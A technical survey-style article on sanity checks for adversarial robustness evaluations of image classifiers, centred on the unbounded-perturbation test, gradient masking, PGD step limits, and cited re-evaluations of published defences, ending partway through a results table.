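# Passive sanity checks for adversarial robustness evaluations: the unbounded-perturbation test and related diagnostics

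## Why a failed attack proves little, and how sanity checks help

Passive sanity checks for adversarial robustness evaluations are simple tests for signs that an attack on a machine-learning model is broken. Researchers measure how well a model withstands hostile inputs by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails. But an attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is broken, and the count is the same either way. The best-known check removes every limit on how far the attack may change an input, at which point a working attack should succeed every time. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, so the definitions below use images.

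### Adversarial examples and the limits on an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. The standard illustration is a photograph that a classifier puts in the wrong class after an attacker changes its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as "evasion", in which the attacker acts after training and alters the inputs, not the model.

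The stated limits form the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters and any added defence, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Evaluations of defences usually assume white-box access, following the old security principle that a design will not stay secret.

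The attacker's most important capability here is the perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. A norm measures the size of that change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change by that much at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares) may not exceed ε, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

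A robustness figure means very little without its norm and budget, because a change can be small in one norm and large in another. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures, is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 produces one with an ℓ2 length of only 1, but its ℓ∞ size is about 32 times the budget.

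Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded threat models are "highly limited" and match real attackers poorly. They defend them by arguing that a precise limit makes a claim falsifiable, and that a model which fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### Robust accuracy and PGD

Robust accuracy and attack success rate both summarise an evaluation, but they have different denominators. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of the full test set that the model still classifies correctly under attack, and attack success rate as the share of initially correct inputs on which the attack succeeds. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack then makes it misclassify 45 of those, robust accuracy is 45% and the attack success rate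 is 50%.

The attack behind many of these figures is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard choice. It works on the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on input x with true label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD starts from the image, or from a random point near it, and repeats one update:

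$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point that has strayed outside the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞ the projection is just clipping, one pixel value at a time:

$$\Pi(z)_i = \min\left(\max(z_i,\; x_i - \varepsilon),\; x_i + \varepsilon\right)$$

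A second clip to the range from 0 to 1 keeps the result a valid image.

Two pixels have original values of 0.50 and 0.20, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02. Partway through the attack, they are at 0.52 and 0.21, and their gradients are +0.003 and −1.7. The signs are +1 and −1, so the step moves the values to 0.54 and 0.19. The first value must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, so the projection reduces it to 0.53. The second is within its allowed interval and stays at 0.19.

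The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so gradient values of 0.003 and 1.7 produce steps of equal length. PGD therefore depends entirely on the signs being right. A pixel does not move if its gradient is exactly zero, and it moves mostly at random if its gradient is mostly noise.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

What an evaluator would like to know is the model's average loss when every input has suffered the worst allowed change:

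$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Computing that inner maximum exactly is usually intractable for a neural network, so the evaluator runs an attack and uses the point where the attack ends. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can be certain a given attack finds the "most adversarial" example.

An input is robust only if no allowed change to it fools the model, but an attack tries only some of those changes. If one works, the input is not robust. If none works, the evaluation counts the input as correct, even though a change the attack didn't try might fool the model. Measured robust accuracy on a given test set is therefore at least as high as the true figure, provided the attack stayed within its budget.

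Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this formally. Write R for the true worst-case risk and R̂ for the risk under a particular attack f. They call the gap the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta, f)$$

In ordinary machine learning, the loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and more data makes it more precise. R̂, by contrast, is always biased in the model's favor, and more test images do not reduce that bias. Random testing doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

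The size of the gap varies widely between defences. Uesato and colleagues attacked several published defences with a method that needs no gradients. One defence, which cleans up images before classification, had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet photos under the original style of evaluation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The new attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A model defended by Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples made by PGD as training data, stayed close to its 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

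Mądry and colleagues had some reason to expect that. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD came close to the highest loss on their networks, though they note that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. It is little evidence that PGD will work on the next defence, which may have changed the features of the network that made it work.

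Overturning an inflated figure takes a lot of work. An empirical claim such as "47% robust accuracy" already allows for failures, so, as Jung and Szyller point out, a single adversarial example does not refute it, whereas one counterexample refutes a certified defence, which comes with a proof about specific inputs. To challenge an empirical claim, a critic has to build a better attack and run it over the test set. Carlini and colleagues say that in the best-known re-evaluation, the 2018 survey described below, re-implementing the defences took five times longer than attacking them. They also estimate that only one paper re-evaluates old defences for every ten that propose something new. This is a good argument for low-effort checks that the original evaluators or sceptical readers can apply first.

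### Gradient masking

The most studied reason for an attack to miss adversarial examples is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't point towards those examples, so PGD and similar attacks fail to find them. A defence can mask gradients without making the model any safer, and its designers may not realise it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes of masking that comes from how a defence is built rather than from what a network learns during training.

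Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence is non-differentiable or numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow. Its designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, wrote a special attack for the discrete codes, and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

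Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence rescaled each image by a random amount and padded it at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over many more draws as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random draws at each step reduced accuracy to zero and did not require especially heavy computation.

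Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds an image through a long chain of computations, each taking the previous output as its input. The chain acts as an extremely deep network, so the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows uncontrollably as it passes back through the layers. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to "purify" images this way, reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. An attack that replaced the unusable gradient with an approximate one reduced accuracy to 9%.

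These cases come from a survey of nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. The other two, adversarial training and a close variant of it, held up.

The count of seven out of nine comes from one past conference and shouldn't be used to estimate how many evaluations are wrong today, but the problem did persist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen later defences they attacked, even though nearly all had already been tested against adaptive attacks (attacks designed for the particular defence). They chose these defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random.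 Masking also still occurs unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, traced zero gradients in ordinary trained networks to floating-point instability, which made the networks look more robust than they were.

### Passive tests and active tests

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced the distinction between passive and active tests in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They compare a defence evaluation to a mathematical proof. Mathematicians can reject a proof by pointing to a bad line, without disproving the theorem, and Zimmermann and colleagues want something similar for robustness claims. They write that existing practice is limited to "looking for artifacts that indicate something has gone (terribly) wrong". These passive tests leave the defended model unchanged and examine results that the evaluation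 already produces or that a simple rerun yields. The proposed alternative is an active test, which "purposefully injects adversarial examples into a defense" and checks whether the attack finds them.

Either kind of test can err in two ways. It can miss a flaw by passing an attack that is too weak, which some papers call a false positive. It can also give a false alarm by failing an attack whose result at the stated budget is about right. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust the evaluation, but it doesn't show whether the defence works.

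Athalye and colleagues first presented passive tests as a set in their ICLR survey, which listed five signs of masked gradients. These include an unbounded attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. They cautioned that the signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases". After a conference talk, Carlini (2018) expanded several of them into practical advice in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. That page is now marked as out of date and refers readers to the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which includes the advice in a much longer checklist.

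The checklist has nine authors from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. They meant it as a living document, dated its list of common flaws to 18 February 2019, and expected other flaws to become common later. Its most serious category includes basic sanity tests on attack success rates, along with stating a threat model. They included each item because they knew of broken evaluations that it would have exposed.

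Even so, they warn in bold type that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and they think blindly following the checklist would probably do more harm than good. Some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every recommendation. One of the strongest defences they knew of was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, whose paper does not follow every recommendation. According to Athalye and colleagues, though, that paper's evaluation did include all the tests on the shorter 2018 list.

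In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers had mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply by hand. They proposed six indicators that software can compute: two before the attack starts, three after it finishes, and one from a separate attack with no limit on the perturbation. As evidence of neglect, they cite the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. That seems only partly right, since most of those evaluations had followed the central recommendation to try adaptive attacks, but the attacks weren't good enough. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations can overestimate robustness even when people follow the guidelines. They also say that passing their indicators, like passing software tests, shows only that certain known failures are absent, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

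Researchers still run such diagnostics on new defences. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, reports a check that its gradients are usable and credits the method to the 2018 survey and to Tramèr and colleagues. But practice remains uneven. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation of attacks as often "inconsistent and unreliable", and blames mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem, with no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

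## The unbounded-perturbation test: why it must succeed and how to run it

With no limit on the changes, an attacker can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. No image classifier can be robust to that, so if an attack still fails, something is wrong with the attack. Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that any classifier should have 0% robust accuracy under unbounded distortion, and that an attack that stays below 100% success at a large enough budget needs improving. Carlini and colleagues repeated the test in their 2019 checklist, where they take a failure to mean that someone is applying the attack incorrectly.

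### What a large budget guarantees

Pixel values have a fixed range, so even an "unbounded" perturbation of an image has a finite maximum size. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the two ℓ∞ budgets that matter are 0.5 and 1.

Take a plain grey image in which every value is 0.5. Any value x_i in any valid image lies between 0 and 1, so

$$|x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every test image into the same grey image. The model gives that grey image one label, say "cat", and is wrong about every test image that did not show a cat. With ten equally common classes, that is 90% of the test set, so true robust accuracy is at most 10%. Carlini and colleagues use this argument to rule out any claim of better-than-random accuracy at this budget. Strictly, the upper limit is the share of test images in the class the model assigns to the grey image.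 If 60% of a test set belongs to one class, the argument excludes only accuracies above 60%.

The argument doesn't work for any budget ε below 0.5, because an all-black image can brighten only to ε and an all-white image can darken only to 1 − ε, so the two can't reach the same image.

A budget of 0.5 also does not force accuracy to zero. Suppose a model answers "cat" unless every pixel value is above 0.9. An attack with a budget of 0.5 cannot change the answer on a cat picture that has even one value below 0.4, because it cannot raise that value above 0.9.

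At a budget of 1 there is no such refuge. Any two valid images x and x′ satisfy

$$|x_i - x'_i| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } i,$$

so the attacker can reach every valid image from every other. If the model gives at least two different labels across all valid images, then for any true label y there is some image that it labels as something other than y. That image is an adversarial example for every input whose true label is y, and true robust accuracy is 0%. The only models this leaves out are those that give the same answer to everything. Such a model is right about 10% of a balanced ten-class test set and no attack can change that, a trivial exception to the rule that "any classifier" must fall to zero.

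The two thresholds are easy to confuse. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran PGD without projecting back to an ℓ∞ ball and expected 0% accuracy because every pixel can be set to 0.5. The resulting grey image guarantees only chance-level accuracy, but 0% was still the correct expectation because an attack without projection can use the full pixel range. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested, 24 fell to 0% and one kept 4%.

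Under ℓ2, the same two guarantees need budgets of √d/2 and √d, where d is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so these budgets are about 27.7 and 55.4.

### Existence and search

The full-range proof also provides an attack. An attacker can keep two test images that the model labels differently and, for any input, submit one whose predicted label is wrong for that input. This needs no gradients and beats every defence at a budget of 1, but it is useless as a test because it gives no information about the attack that produced the published robust accuracy. That attack searches step by step from the original image, and the test checks whether its search finds an adversarial example, which the proof guarantees exists.

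Removing the budget enlarges the region the attack can search but doesn't fix the gradients that guide it. PGD doesn't move when the gradient is zero and moves erratically when it is noisy, whether the budget is 8/255 or 1. Pintor and colleagues describe a related failure, "unreachable misclassification", in which the attack gets stuck in a flat region or a poor local minimum of its loss. They expect this to happen to an unconstrained attack too, even though its search region contains images of every class.

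The unbounded run therefore has to keep every part of the original attack that might be at fault. If an evaluator switches to a better loss function for the test and passes, the result doesn't validate the robust accuracy in the paper, which was measured with the old loss function.

### The procedure

For a white-box ℓ∞ evaluation with PGD, the test goes like this:

1. Take the attack as the evaluation used it, with the same loss, the same way of computing gradients and the whole defence in place.
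2. Set the budget to 1, and keep the clipping that holds pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. If the attack begins from a random point near the image, leave the size of that random offset as it was.
4. Increase the number of steps, the step size or both until the attack can cross the pixel range.
5. Run it on images that the model classifies correctly, and count a success if the model misclassifies any point along the way.
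6. If some images survive, double the number of steps and try those again.

Not every published description of the test keeps the clipping. In the pseudocode of Pintor and colleagues, the unconstrained attack skips the whole projection step, which in their general algorithm enforces both the budget and the pixel range. If implemented as written, the attack can move a pixel value to 3 or −7. It could then pass the test only because the model makes mistakes on inputs that aren't valid images. With a budget of 1 and the clipping left in, the attack can reach every valid image and no other input.

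The random start can also invalidate the test, though less obviously. Many implementations draw the starting offset uniformly from the allowed region, so raising the budget also raises the offset. With offsets between −1 and 1, about half of all pixel values land on exactly 0 or 1 after clipping, and the image is mostly noise. An ordinary classifier will probably misclassify it before the attack computes any gradients. The attack would then reach 100% success in the test, even though its gradients might be worthless.

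### How far the attack can move

Step 4 matters because an attack can have an unlimited budget and still be unable to go anywhere. Each PGD step changes a pixel value by at most α, and clipping to the valid range never moves a value further from where it started. After N steps,

$$|x_i^{N} - x_i^{0}| \le N\alpha.$$

Ten steps of 2/255 can move a value by at most 20/255, or about 0.078. That is two and a half times a budget of 8/255, so the setting is reasonable for the original evaluation. It is unsuitable for an unbounded run because the steps would still limit the perturbation to 0.078, which is far too small. Moving a value by 0.5 takes 64 steps of this size, and crossing the full range takes 128.

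Those are minimums for a gradient whose sign never changes. If the sign is right for a pixel only 60% of the time, that pixel makes one net step of progress in every five, so it needs about 320 steps instead of 64.

Pintor and colleagues re-ran an evaluation whose attack could not reach the edge of its perturbation budget. The defence was an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, and the original evaluation used ten PGD steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031. Starting from the original image, that attack can change a pixel value by at most 0.03. Removing the constraints did not let it go any further, and it failed on three of the ten images they tried. When they raised the number of steps to 100, the unconstrained attack no longer failed on any image, and robust accuracy at the original budget fell from 48% to 0%.

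In that case the short reach had also ruined the bounded evaluation, so the failed test correctly indicated a problem. But an attack with ten steps of 2/255 may be adequate at 8/255 and fail the unbounded test only because it has too few steps. Readers should therefore calculate the attack's maximum reach, N × α, before drawing a conclusion from a failed test.

Carlini and colleagues say that the number of iterations an attack needs is generally proportional to the distortion allowed and inversely proportional to the step size. Going from 8/255 to the full range multiplies the allowed distortion by about 32, so an attack that converged in 100 steps might need 3,200 at the same step size. Most inputs will need far fewer, since the attack can stop at the first misclassification. Larger steps reduce computation, but they can jump over a slope that small steps would have followed. It seems best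 to add steps first and enlarge them only if the computation becomes a problem. The doubling in step 6 also comes from Carlini and colleagues, as a general check on convergence. If twice as many steps produce more successes, the first run was too short.

### Reporting distance instead of success

A working attack reaches 100% success against strong and weak defences alike, so the success rate of an unbounded attack carries no information about the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how much distortion the attack needed, as a mean or a median over the test images. The quantity this estimates is the average smallest distance to an adversarial example,

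$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' :\, f(x') \ne y} D(x, x')\right],$$

where f(x′) is the model's label for x′ and D is the chosen measure of distance. The estimate errs in the same direction as measured robust accuracy. An attack may stop at an adversarial example that is further away than the nearest one, so the distances it finds can only be too large.

The median distance is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*. Extreme values barely affect it. If five images need distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20. But the median can also hide failed attacks. An image on which the attack fails has no distance, and if the evaluator counts it as infinite, the mean becomes infinite while the median hardly moves. An attack could fail on 40% of its inputs and still yield a respectable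 median. Evaluations should therefore report the success rate alongside the distance, as a check on the attack.

PGD needs adapting before its distances are meaningful. It is designed to maximize the loss, so without a budget it continues well past the first misclassification, and the distance to its final image is arbitrary. One remedy is an attack built to find the smallest successful change. Another is to keep PGD and search over budgets separately for each image, trying 0.5, then 0.25 if the attack succeeds or 0.75 if it fails, and so on. Eight trials locate the smallest working budget to within 1/256, provided a larger budget never makes the attack do worse. Carlini and colleagues also allow imposing an artificial limit, stating it, and counting anything beyond it as a failure. The attack is then bounded, so its success rate is informative again.

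*AttackBench* applies the unbounded test to 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran them against a set of known models, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and recorded both the distances and the success rate at an infinite perturbation budget. They cite the 2019 checklist for using that rate to detect misapplied attacks. On CIFAR-10, several PGD variants scored 100%. The lowest score was 38%, for one library's version of the BB attack, and two libraries' versions of the ℓ2 attack DeepFool scored 98.6% and 84.9%. If anything, the low scores overstate the attacks' success, because images that the model already misclassifies count as successes at distance zero. However, the software may not be responsible for all of the shortfall, since one of the five CIFAR-10 models was a defence that obfuscates its gradients.

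### Variants of the test

Many papers raise the budget to a large finite value instead of removing it. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), for example, shows accuracy against seven-step PGD falling to zero as the budget grows, and takes this as a sign that the defence does not mask gradients. Reaching 100% attack success at a finite budget is as good as passing the unbounded test, and arguably better, since the attack had less room. If some accuracy remains, the result is harder to interpret. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that 40-step PGD left 8.12% accuracy at a budget of 64/255. Neither the grey-image proof nor the full-range proof applies at that budget, which is about 0.25, so the remaining 8.12% could have been real robustness. The paper completes the test by also reporting 0% accuracy at a budget printed as "255/25",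 evidently a misprint for 255/255.

The same paper checks for all five of the 2018 warning signs, finds none, and concludes that its method does not use gradient masking. This kind of reasoning became common enough that Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

A second variant starts from a blank image and aims for a chosen class. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes its use on a defence that randomly changes an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. An unbounded attack aimed at "cat" gave the blank image cat-like features. This suggested that the attack could optimise through the defence, at least for large changes, and that the defence relied on features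 a person would recognise, as robust models often do. The paper's own adaptive attack nevertheless reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at 8/255.

The blank-image variant is stricter than the standard test in one respect, because the attack has to reach a particular class rather than any wrong one. But it tests the model around one artificial starting point, whereas robust accuracy depends on gradients near real photographs. Someone also has to judge the resulting image by eye. The variant is therefore better for illustrating what a model has learned than for replacing a count over test images.

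The automated version is the sixth of the indicators by Pintor and colleagues, which they call I6 or "unconstrained attack failure". For a single input x,

$$I_6(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the unconstrained attack on } x \text{ fails} \\ 0 & \text{if it succeeds.} \end{cases}$$

To save computing time, their software evaluates I6 on a small subset of the test images, ten in their experiments, and reports a problem if I6 equals 1 for any of them. In their protocol, this check comes last, when the other indicators have detected no problem and the bounded attack still fails. They say the problem is easy to detect, but repairing it usually requires designing a new loss function by hand.

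Ten images are enough to expose an attack that often gets stuck. If the unconstrained attack fails on a share p of inputs, a random sample of ten includes at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10. That is about 97% when p is 30%, but only about 34% when p is 4%, the share of images that survived in Gomes's one exception. Catching a 4% failure rate with 95% probability takes 74 images. A small sample saves only a modest amount of computation if the attack stops at the first misclassification, so there's a good case for using a hundred images or more.

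### Models that can reject inputs

Some defences add a detector that refuses to classify suspicious inputs. An attack on such a model has to fool the classifier and escape the detector, as Zimmermann and colleagues require in their tests. This requirement affects both proofs.

The full-range proof still holds for a model with a detector if the model accepts at least two valid images and gives them different labels. Any usable detector meets this condition, since it has to accept most ordinary images. Zimmermann and colleagues set the detectors they study to reject 5% of clean inputs. The grey-image proof fails because a detector may reject the grey image, which then no longer counts as a successful attack. For example, a model that accepts only nearly black and nearly white images, and labels them "night" and "snow", can be robust on both at a budget of 0.5. The test therefore has to use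 the full range for models with detectors.

The evaluation code should also count an attack as successful only when the detector accepts the input and the model misclassifies it. If every rejected input counts as a success, an unbounded attack can pass the test by producing noise. Under the correct definition, an attack that ignores the detector may fail because, without a bound, it moves further from anything the detector would accept.

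Pintor and colleagues found the second problem in a defence called Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a "reject" class to the classifier's outputs. The original attack sometimes got stuck in that class, and it failed on all ten images even without constraints. More iterations and a loss that accounted for the reject class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. Against another defence with a detector, a standard automated attack could not get around the rejections and failed on seven of ten images without constraints.

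*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) proposes a defence that combines random sampling with rejection, but runs the large-budget check without sampling and argues that the rejection scheme need not be considered. The resulting drop to 0% accuracy is good evidence about gradients in the underlying network, but it doesn't show whether an attack can defeat the complete defence.

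### Randomised models

When a model's answer varies between runs, it may misclassify an image on one run and not on the next, which changes how to count a success on a single image. The grey-image ceiling still holds on average. If the model labels the grey image as class c with probability p_c, its expected accuracy over ten balanced classes is one tenth of the sum of the p_c, which is 10% because those probabilities add up to 1.

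The test is too easy to pass if one error in ten runs counts as a successful attack. If the model has a 10% chance of misclassifying a clean image on each run, it will make at least one error in ten runs about 65% of the time without any attack. Athalye and colleagues also report results under a strict rule that counts an attack as successful only if the model is wrong in all ten runs. Against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, their attack reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 to 0% by the ordinary count and to somewhat under 10% by the strict one.

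Under the strict rule, even a very good attack can have a success rate below 100%. If the model is wrong about the final image with probability 0.99 on each run, it is wrong on all ten runs only about 90% of the time. An evaluator who uses this rule for the unbounded test should let the attack continue after the first error, until the model is consistently wrong.

Zhang and colleagues studied a randomised defence, so they repeated every measurement ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation. They also attacked every image, including those the model had misclassified at first, since it might classify them correctly on the next run.

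It helps to remove the model's randomness first. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing one random draw and checking that the attack succeeds against the resulting deterministic model. If an unbounded attack still fails, the attack has some fault unrelated to randomness. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually, average the gradient over several draws at each step, and check whether the unbounded attack still succeeds.

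## What passing or failing the unbounded test shows

A weak attack can pass the unbounded test because any adversarial example counts, no matter how far it is from the original image. Robust accuracy depends only on adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, and an attack can miss all of those while still finding others much farther away.

### How a broken attack can pass

Take an image with a single pixel of value 0.5, and let δ be the change an attacker makes to it. The budget is 0.03. The correct-class margin m(δ) is the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class, so the model is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Suppose the margin follows three straight lines:

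$$m(\delta) = \begin{cases} 2.5 + 100\,\delta & -0.03 \le \delta \le -0.01 \\ 1 - 50\,\delta & -0.01 \le \delta \le 0 \\ 1 - \delta/0.3 & \delta \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The margin is 1 at the start. To the right it falls slowly and reaches 0 at +0.3. To the left it first rises to 1.5 at −0.01, then drops steeply, crosses zero at −0.025 and ends at −0.5 at the edge of the budget.

An attack that follows the gradient to reduce the margin moves in the positive direction, because the margin initially rises in the negative direction. After three steps of 0.01 it reaches the edge of the budget, where the margin is still 0.9 and the projection stops it from going further. The evaluation then counts the image as robust, even though every change between −0.03 and −0.025 makes the model misclassify it.

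Without the budget, the same attack keeps moving right and finds an adversarial example on its 31st step, so it passes the test. An evaluator who measures distance instead of success rate will get 0.31, about twelve times the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The gradients in this example are exact and correctly show which way the margin falls, so they are not masked in the sense of being missing or noisy. The attack fails because a small hump separates the starting point from the nearby adversarial examples, and more steps won't get the attack over it.

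Random starting points would help here. A third of the allowed interval lies to the left of the hump's peak, and an attack that starts there slides down to the adversarial examples. Ten random starts would all miss with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. Random starts can help far less in a real image. If 20 pixels each had to start to the left of a hump like this one, a random start would work about once in 3.5 billion tries.

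Real attacks have passed in the same way, including those on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence. Another example is the original attack on a defence that randomly transforms its input, one of seven older defences in an experiment by Pintor and colleagues.

### What a failure can mean

Failing the unbounded test proves that the attack missed an existing adversarial example, provided the attack could use the full pixel range and the model doesn't assign every input the same class. It doesn't show why the attack missed it. There are at least five possible causes, with different implications for the published robust accuracy.

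The test's designers had masked gradients in mind as the cause of failure. Masked gradients also weaken the bounded attack, so the published robust accuracy is probably too high.

The attack may take too few steps, or its steps may be too small. The maximum reach, N × α, reveals this when PGD uses the sign of the gradient, but not when a custom implementation multiplies the step size by the raw gradient. With a step size of 0.01 and gradient values around one millionth, 50 steps move a pixel by about 0.0000005. Pintor and colleagues found that the original evaluations of two defences with detectors had left out the sign function. An attack with steps this small is useless at any budget, whereas one that is only too slow to cross the pixel range can still work at small budgets.

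A saturated loss can stop an attack completely. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, written z. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the model is extremely confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to 0. If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by 110, each of the other probabilities is about 10^−48, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers most networks use. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD leaves the input unchanged. Dividing all the logits by 10 keeps the model's answers the same but reduces the lead to 11. The other probabilities rise to about 0.00002, and because PGD uses only the sign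 of the gradient, even a tiny gradient produces a full step.

Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* that the scale of a model's logits can make PGD overestimate robustness. They divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 model by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate. The paper also introduced AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On the same model, AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% the model scores without an attack. A combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

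To avoid the problem, Croce and Hein proposed the "difference of logits ratio", or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so overconfidence no longer affects the loss. But Pintor and colleagues found that on one defence with a reject class, the logits were often nearly equal, which made the denominator tiny and the DLR loss unusable.

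An evaluation can also fail the unbounded test because the model has an option to reject inputs. A standard attack lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, so a model that rejects uncertain inputs will reject the resulting inputs. The attack has to raise the model's confidence in a wrong class instead. Otherwise, the rejected inputs will make the model look robust in both the unbounded test and the bounded evaluation.

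The last cause is a coding error. Some attack code returns only the final point, even if the attack found an adversarial example earlier, and this inflates the published figure too. An evaluator may also raise the budget in the configuration file while the projection function keeps using the old value, which affects only the test.

### Six robust models that failed

Pintor and colleagues ran the unbounded test on six published robust models. Five came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, and the sixth came from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019). They attacked each model with AutoPGD, once with cross-entropy and once with DLR. They measured robust accuracy on 100 images at 8/255 and ran the unbounded attack on ten.

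The table shows their results alongside RobustBench's figures from April 2026. In the middle two columns, the cross-entropy result comes first and the DLR result second. Each model except the last is named after its first author.

| Model | Unbounded failures out of 10 | Accuracy under AutoPGD | AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 4, 3 | 59%, 55% | 59.53% | 59.53% |
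| Sehwag | 4, 4 | 62%, 57% | 57.14% | 57.14% |
| Wu (two networks listed) | 4, 3 | 62%, 59% | 60.04%, 56.17% | 60.04%, 56.17% |
| Rebuffi (five networks listed) | 4, 5 | 64%, 65% | 56.66% to 66.58% | 56.66% to 66.56% |
| Ding | 2, 2 | 47%, 49% | 41.44% | 41.44% |
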